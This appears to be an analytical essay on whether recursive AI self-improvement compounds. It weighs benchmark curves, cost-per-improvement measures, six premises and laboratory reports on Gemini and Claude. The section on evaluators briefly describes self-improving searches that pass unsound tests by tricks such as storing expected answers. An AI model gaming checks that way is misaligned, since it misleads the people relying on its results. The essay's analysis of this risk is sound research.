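An agent that scores 40% on a benchmark can gain at most 60 more points, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This holds even if the agent's abilities are growing faster and faster, so a flattening benchmark curve is weak evidence against compounding.

The paper's main criterion is that revision levels off whenever the set of edits the loop can reach stays fixed, and can avoid levelling off only if that set keeps growing. The proof of the second half assumes that every round raises the score by at least some fixed amount. If that amount were 0.01, the score would pass 1 after at most 100 rounds, which contradicts the definition of $V$. The second half can therefore apply only to a measure with no maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed maximum is their most important assumption, and that an open-ended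 goal might not have one.

### Cost per further improvement

A better test measures how much work the next improvement takes. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work, and "grind" for success that takes a lot of work. It cites OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, using some 130 billion output tokens. We can't infer from the size of that effort whether the next proof will take less work.

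His criterion for recursive self-improvement applies the idea to the job of building a better system. Let $w_t(q)$ be the least work with which system $t$ can produce an improvement of size $q$ on itself. The loop shows recursive gain if system $t$ helped to produce system $t+1$ and

$$w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q).$$

A successor also passes if it can make a larger improvement with the same work. Because every system has to improve on itself, the test is harder to pass when the remaining improvements are more difficult. It tests for acceleration, $a > b$, which is a stricter condition than compounding.

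Suppose a loop halves an agent's failures three times, raising its score from 40% to 70%, 85% and then 92.5%. If the three steps cost $1,000, $700 and $490, each halving is 30% cheaper than the one before. The loop can still seem to be slowing down, because the gains in points shrink from 30 to 15 to 7.5.

If the cost of each halving kept falling at that rate, an endless series of halvings would cost only $1,000/(1 − 0.7), or about $3,333. Sunehag points out that this can't go on if work comes in whole steps, because a job that takes 1,000 steps can be shortened at most 999 times. A longer series needs larger improvements for the same work, or more outside information.

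The measure has two weaknesses. First, someone must decide which improvements are comparable, and halving a failure rate of 85% may be a very different job from halving one of 40%. Second, nobody can observe the least possible work, because a successful run gives only an upper bound on it. Sunehag's version for systems with random outputs is more practical. It compares the budgets that the old and new systems need to succeed with the same probability, which an experimenter can estimate by running each system many times.

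### The argument in its holders' terms

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and research organisations and AI companies now make more specific versions of the argument. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI systems able to do all the work of AI development could create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even if computing power stayed the same. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calls the industry's trillion-dollar spending a bet on AI that makes better AI and admits that current revenue can't justify it.

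Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes both views in its report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

For loops that search over an agent's harness, the argument needs six premises:

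1. The loop keeps the improvements it finds.
2. An agent that is better at its tasks is also better at improving agents.
3. Good ideas don't become scarce faster than the improver gets better at finding them.
4. The evaluator can still tell better from worse as the tasks get harder.
5. Computation and time don't limit the experiments.
6. The frozen base model doesn't set a ceiling on what a better harness can do.

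Forethought's version doesn't need the last premise, since it includes the training of new models.

### Does the loop keep its gains?

A harness is a set of files, so an improvement stays until someone removes it. Chen and colleagues contrast this with updates to a model's weights during use, which last only for a session. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes.

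Sunehag gives a small example of how much work this can save. A program receives a string of bits that grows by one bit at each stage, and must report each time whether the number of ones is odd. If it starts over at each stage, it has to read the whole string. If it keeps the previous answer and its place in the string, it reads only the new bit. By his count, 100 stages take 5,150 units of work without the saved results and 200 with them.

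He calls this pattern cumulative deepening. Later achievements would take more and more work from the original starting point, but saved results keep them within reach. This is not recursive improvement, because the program never gets better at making further progress. In the example, the hundredth stage takes two units of work, the same as the first.

Saved components can also make later changes take more work. Sunehag proves for one kind of system that replacing a component takes work proportional to the number of stored responses that later tasks rely on, while keeping the old one takes a small fixed amount. Suppose 50 tools in a harness read notes in the same format. Switching to a better format would mean converting the notes or changing the tools. A short adapter that translates between the two formats can avoid most of this work, but only if the old notes remain available.

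What the loop keeps also matters. Chen and colleagues mention work on "scientific amnesia", in which a system behaves better from one research campaign to the next but accumulates no knowledge of method. Such a system would satisfy this premise without getting better at research.

This is the best supported of the six premises. The main exceptions are the harnesses that did no better on held-out tasks and so had little real gain to keep.

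### Is a better agent a better improver?

Sunehag uses chess to show why a system can have one of the two abilities without the other. A chess engine can use a table that lists the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. Playing chess, building such a table and writing a better program for building tables are three different tasks, and playing many games is not an efficient way to do the other two.

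The evidence for harnesses is mixed. Proposers that Hyperagents evolved in two domains worked well in a third, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did better when its evolved agents wrote the edits. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be.

The base model also has to be good enough to benefit from designing its own improvement process. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model do this while it ran. This worked better than fixed procedures, including the reflective search that GEPA uses, when the model was strong, but worse when it was medium-strength. STOP showed a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

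Wu, Xu and colleagues find that systems have improved how they produce later updates only "in limited settings", which seems right. An evolved proposer can be better than a crude one, so $a$ can exceed 1 for at least one step, but the advantage was much smaller when the starting agent was already good. No experiment has yet shown $a$ staying above 1 over several steps.

### Do good ideas become scarce too quickly?

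Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how quickly gains shrink when an agent keeps revising its work. They gave mini-swe-agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real bugs, with five runs per bug in each of six conditions. After every attempt, they ran the project's tests and recorded the highest share of tests passed so far.

| Base model | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
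| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |

For Sonnet, $r$ is about 0.43 at both steps. If it stayed there, all later rounds together would add only about 2 more points. For Haiku, $r$ is 0.37 and then 0.92, which shows how unreliable it is to estimate a trend from three gains.

The agent revised its patches but not its harness, so nothing in the experiment could make it better at improving things. With $a$ fixed at 1, a ratio of 0.43 would mean that further progress became about 2.3 times as hard each round, and a self-revising loop would have to more than double its productivity every round to keep up. The 2.3 estimate is probably too high, because solved bugs add zeros to the average, the unsolved ones are harder, and the agent stopped as soon as a bug passed. All of these would shrink the gains even if good ideas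 were plentiful.

The researchers also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. Within a session, each commit (a saved set of changes) changed about 77% as much code as the one before. In 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, the figure was 86%. People also make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the shrinking changes don't show that the agents had run out of reachable improvements.

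Evidence from human research casts more doubt on the premise. Sunehag cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. In the notation above, $b$ was larger than $a$.

Progress can still speed up under those conditions if total effort grows fast enough. If each comparable improvement takes 30% more work than the last, but the amount of work done each month doubles, improvements will come more often. Sunehag points to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, where the number of commits grew more than fivefold in a year and reached 7.38 billion in September 2026. A laboratory could therefore see rapid progress even as each improvement takes more work, and mistake the growth in its effort for compounding gains.

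New ideas can also make further improvement possible. Sunehag expects progress to follow a series of S-shaped curves, in which each new method improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off until another replaces it. In the searches over programs, the new ideas often came from people, such as the mathematicians who noticed a symmetry or enlarged a family of functions. Eurisko also stalled without new representations from its programmer. This premise probably depends most on whether a loop can come up with its own reformulations, and the experiments so far give little sign that it can do so reliably.

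### Can evaluators keep up?

*The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge and their collaborators, describes how a self-improving agent usually slows or stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed set of tests can detect. The researchers propose a method for keeping the agent improving, and they think the method could also reduce computing costs.

Sunehag proves that a single fixed evaluator can, in principle, remain hard to satisfy at ever higher levels. In effect, his construction lists everything a given system could produce within a certain amount of work and accepts only something that isn't on the list. The proof shows that hard tests exist, but passing them need not be useful.

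Useful tests are harder to write. Sunehag calls a test sound if everything that passes it meets the real goal, and complete if everything that meets the goal passes. Unit tests for a program are usually complete but not sound, because a program can pass them by storing the expected answers.

An unsound test is a particular problem when a search looks for the way to pass that takes the least work. If an honest solution takes 80 units of work and a trick takes 50, the search will favor the trick, and a more efficient improver will find it sooner. Better improvers may therefore need better evaluators just to keep results from getting worse.

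Tests can also reject good work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program and checked it on patches known to be correct. The correct patch failed in 23 of the 50 tasks, which they traced to five faults in the scorer. They repaired the two faults that affected several tasks and chose a new set of bugs. A loop with no one to run such a check would have wasted attempts on problems that no patch could solve.

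Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. They find that self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is strongest. Nearly all the papers they surveyed improve a system against a fixed outside standard. Very few let the system revise the standard too, which it would have to do if it outgrew its tests and had no human help.

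This premise holds fairly well for mathematics and program speed, where a checker can test a better answer as easily as a worse one. It is much weaker for legal or office work, and weakest for choosing which problems are worth solving. Chen and colleagues treat that choice as a separate question, because a system has to choose a problem before there is anything to verify.

### Do computation and time limit the experiments?

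Forethought identifies two obstacles to rapid self-improvement. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks both will slow progress but sees plausible workarounds, because better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient.

Harness search avoids most of the training time, but it still has to run agents on tasks. Sunehag's accounting shows what happens when agents take over work from people. If an improvement needs $h$ hours of human work and $m$ hours of machine work, and a laboratory can supply $\theta_h$ and $\theta_m$ hours of each per day, the improvement takes at least

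$$\max\left(\frac{h}{\theta_h}, \frac{m}{\theta_m}\right) \text{ days.}$$

Suppose an improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 machine-hours, and the laboratory has 10 human hours and 200 machine-hours available per day. The human work takes 10 days and the machine work takes 5, so if they run in parallel, the project takes 10 days. Agents then cut the human work to 20 hours but raise the machine work to 1,600 machine-hours. The human work now takes 2 days and the machine work takes 8, so the project takes 8 days. Human effort has fallen by 80%, but the project is only 20% shorter and uses 60% more computation. Saving more human time would not shorten it further.

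Adding agents can save time, but it also uses many more tokens. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's analysis of results that OpenAI published for groups of agents on a security benchmark. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total, and 16 needed about four times as many. If the 16 agents share the work equally, each uses about a quarter of the tokens that one agent would, so the group could finish in roughly a quarter of the time.

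Simulation might make experiments cheaper. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes Dream-RSI, a Google DeepMind system that builds simulators from the records of agents' earlier searches. It can test thousands of search strategies without repeating every expensive experiment. This could help a great deal if strategies that work in the simulator also work in reality. But the records cover only what earlier agents tried, so the simulator is probably least accurate for the most original strategies.

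Computation currently limits these loops. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, and the evidence on self-revision is thin in large part because repeat runs are expensive. A loop could escape the limit by reducing the compute its experiments need, but it would have to do so faster than harder tasks increase that need.

### Does a frozen base model set the ceiling?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues formalize this question by dividing a system into frozen weights $W$ and a harness that can change. They assume that rewriting the harness can make new edits possible without changing $W$, and that the weights set a ceiling $V^{*}(W)$ that no harness the model can build will exceed. Under these assumptions, the system must eventually level off, but its progress before then may be fast and uneven. Raising the ceiling requires changing the model.

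The assumption that there is a ceiling is not very informative, because any score with a maximum has one. What matters is whether $V^{*}(W)$ is well below 100%, and on some tasks it may not be. For example, a model that can write a correct search program can solve a large puzzle that it could never solve by reasoning alone, and the limit is then the computer's speed. The ceiling may be much lower on a task that depends on judgement at every step. The assumption also covers only harnesses that the model can build itself, and a stronger proposer might build a better one.

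The researchers' experiment on software bugs suggests that the base model matters a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully fixed 29% to 38% of the bugs, depending on the condition, and Claude Sonnet fixed 71% to 75%. What the agent learned about its previous attempt made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule one out. None of the conditions gave the agent new tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much harness changes could help.

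Running several agents doesn't necessarily help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of several answers reaches the best agent's ceiling but can't exceed it. This holds for any single task, but over a set of tasks, choosing the right agent for each can beat every agent on its own, as with the two chip-debugging harnesses that together solved 11 of 12 tasks. A majority vote works only if the agents fail on different tasks. In the software experiment, the 30 combinations of model, prompt and run often failed on the same bugs, and a majority of them failed on 23 of the 55.

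The assumption that harness changes extend the model's reach could be tested directly, and the paper proposes an experiment that its authors have not run. The model stays fixed while the harness goes through four stages:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

At each stage, the researchers would measure the share of tasks the model solves in at least one of many attempts. If that share rises across stages, the harness is extending what the model can do, not just helping it succeed more often. If the share stays flat, the model's weights are limiting which tasks it can solve.

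The ARC-AGI-3 experiment came close to this design, and Claude Opus 4.8's score rose by 34 points when the model could keep notes and write tools. Some of that gain came from finishing the same levels in fewer moves. The result is good evidence that a frozen model can have a lot of unused capability, but it doesn't show how much.

### The route through the weights

If the frozen model does set a ceiling, a loop's gains could still compound if it helps train the next model. In AlphaEvolve, the best-known case, Gemini models write the candidate programs, and some of the programs it has found speed up Gemini's training. According to Playtech.ro, Google says that AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel used in that training by 23%. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. The change cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

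The two figures together show how small a part of training the kernel was. If it runs 23% faster, it takes $1/1.23$, or 81%, of its former time. If $f$ is its share of the total training time, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx 0.05.$$

Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

A 1% saving is valuable on a training run that costs many millions of dollars. With it, Google could finish a 100-day run a day early or use about 1% more computation on the model. But for the gains to compound, the slightly better or earlier Gemini would then have to help AlphaEvolve find another 1% saving that the old Gemini would have missed. If it found an extra 0.1% instead, $r$ would be 0.1 and the infinite series would add up to about 1.1%.

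Separate savings can still add up. Ten improvements of 1% each would cut training time by almost 10%. But they could come from ten searches with the same model, so finding them wouldn't show that faster training had made AlphaEvolve any better.

The gain from one kernel is also a poor estimate of everything that AI systems contribute to training. Sunehag points out that public code, much of which agents now help to write, becomes training data for later models. Companies also prepare automatically scored tasks for models to practise on, and in February 2026 nearly half of Scale AI's new projects supporting model training involved such environments. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), Gemini generates some of its own training data and explores solutions to find strategies that don't occur in human data. These contributions could have a much larger effect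 than faster kernels, but none of these sources quantifies it.

This route is slower than harness search because each iteration includes a training run, but a new model raises the limit on what every harness built on it can achieve. Part of the old harness may then be useless, and the loop may have to search again.

### What the laboratories report

Google made two apparently conflicting statements in October 2026. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their successors. Google DeepMind's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automatic but people remain involved.

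iXBT gives some of the figures from the report:

- AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code.
- The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed human edits.
- Argon solved about half of the tasks in an internal test.
- An index of Gemini's performance on 92 benchmarks rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

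The index rose about 30% faster in the later period, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon itself was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI. The conclusion about research speed also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff. The report is therefore good evidence against a very large acceleration by September, but it does not rule out a modest one.

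The two statements are compatible. Models can help to build their successors without making the whole process much faster. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's time and agents reduce that to nothing, the project still takes three-quarters as long. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's work has become, and Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic's own account still treats the choice of research direction as a bottleneck.

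Google DeepMind made stronger claims in November. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to faster model development and better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. GoogleWatchBlog adds that agents control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini. The agents test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results in some parts of the research process. However, the loop is not closed, and no automatic process produces the next Gemini.

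unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. There is also an obvious rival explanation. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Something may have changed between the Argon report and the interview, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models in that time. But a claim without a number, from the head of the company's own laboratory, is weaker evidence than the October figures.

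According to a Gladstone AI report mentioned by iXBT, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind predicted that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. The policy institute IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is much less clear how far such automation would accelerate AI's capabilities.

A steeper line on Google's index wouldn't settle whether the gains compound, because the company's computing power and staff effort are growing too. A more direct test would give two research teams the same chips and the same goal, but give one team the newest model and the other the previous model. If the team with the newest model made comparable improvements at a lower total cost, and its advantage held up over several generations of models, that would be evidence of compounding.
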